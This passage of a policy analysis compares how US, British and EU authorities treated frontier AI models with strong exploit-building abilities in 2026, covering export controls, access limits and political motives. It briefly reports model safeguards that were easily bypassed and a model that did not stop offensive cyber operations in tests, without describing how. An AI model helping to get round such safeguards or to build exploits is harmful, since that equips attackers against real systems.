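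Kimi K3 couldn't build complete exploits, which may have justified a lighter response. A lighter response to GLM-5.3 would be harder to justify on those grounds, because Anthropic found that it could build complete exploits and had weak safeguards. The evidence on safeguards alone gave a stronger reason to restrict GLM-5.3 than Fable 5.

GPT-6 Astra should have been a clear test of the administration's rule, because its cyber ability was well above Mythos Preview's. OpenAI cited its own safety rules both for releasing GPT-6 Astra with strong safeguards and for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. We can't tell from these explanations what the government asked for, or whether it would have stopped the release if OpenAI had wanted to go faster.

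Anthropic also put its later models on general sale. It released Fable 5.1 in September and, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, offers the successor to that model to individuals and businesses at a lower price. The June controls therefore did not become a lasting ban on public versions of Mythos-class models.

Britain's government mostly tested models rather than restricting them. AISI tested American and Chinese models on the same simulated company network, so it treated them more evenly than the US government did. But its role in these cases was to inform people, and British users still depended on decisions made in the US.

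The table sets out the main cases. The last column covers only the US government.

| Model | Cyber evidence at the time | Safeguards | Access | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | first to complete The Last Ones | monitoring without blocking | vetted partners | received briefings; Anthropic chose the limits |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | close to Mythos Preview on The Last Ones; no complete V8 exploits in the standard setup | refusals and filters | public | not covered by the June directive |
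| Fable 5 (June) | same underlying model as Mythos 5 | very strict filters, tightened in June | public, but offline from 12 June to 1 July | export controls, lifted on 30 June |
| Mythos 5 (June) | best at finding and exploiting flaws, by Anthropic's account | fewer than Fable 5 | vetted partners, some restored from 26 June | export controls, with exemptions from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | level with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, by OpenAI's account; no full browser exploit | refusals and filters | about 20 partners, then public from 9 July | asked for the limited preview |
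| Kimi K3 (July) | no complete V8 exploits; one full run of The Last Ones in ten | did not stop offensive operations in tests | open weights | tested it jointly with Britain |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | complete exploits, in Anthropic's tests | easily bypassed | open weights after a two-week delay | CAISI assessed it |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical on OpenAI's scale | refuses requests to build exploits | public, with special cyber models for vetted users | unclear |

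### The rules developers face

The June order lets an American developer release a frontier model without a licence. If the model counts as "covered", the government can ask for early access, and the developer can refuse. But the tests used to decide which models are covered are classified. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials may be able to widen or narrow the review without telling the public, so outsiders may not learn whether two similar models received the same treatment.

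Export law is the stricter part of the system. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models without settling whether it had the power to impose them, so another developer could receive a similar letter. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could publish the technical thresholds that concern it. That would be fairer than writing to one company at a time, because developers would know in advance what they had to do.

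The EU's Code of Practice is more explicit about comparing models, but it does not guarantee that two rivals' models will get the same decision.

### Ability, safeguards, timing or politics?

Ability explains much of the difference in treatment. The administration restricted Mythos-class models and then a rival that performed about as well on some exploit tests, but it did not restrict the weaker GPT-5.5. Ability can't explain why officials who knew about Fable 5 did not object to it on 9 June but shut it down on 12 June. The model was the same on both days, but officials had new information about its safeguards.

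A concern about safeguards also fits Fable 5's return after Anthropic improved its filters. It fits the Sol preview less well, because OpenAI had disclosed no comparable bypass and had strengthened its protections. By then, officials may have decided to review every model of this class before public release.

Timing made some difference too. GPT-5.5 came out before the June order, while Sol arrived just after the dispute over Fable 5, when officials were paying close attention. Delaying a launch is also much easier than withdrawing a product from customers, which may be enough to explain why OpenAI got a negotiated preview and Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline.

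There are good reasons to suspect politics, though. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the June controls. The government's positions were also hard to reconcile. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs noted in SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) that the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the NSA had reportedly obtained an exemption to keep using Mythos.

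The restriction on Sol is evidence against a purely political explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon and still had to delay the model's release. So is the fact that the alarm about Fable 5 came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Politics could still have affected how harshly the government acted. To find out, we would need to see how it responds when someone reports a similar bypass in a Mythos-class model that OpenAI is already selling.
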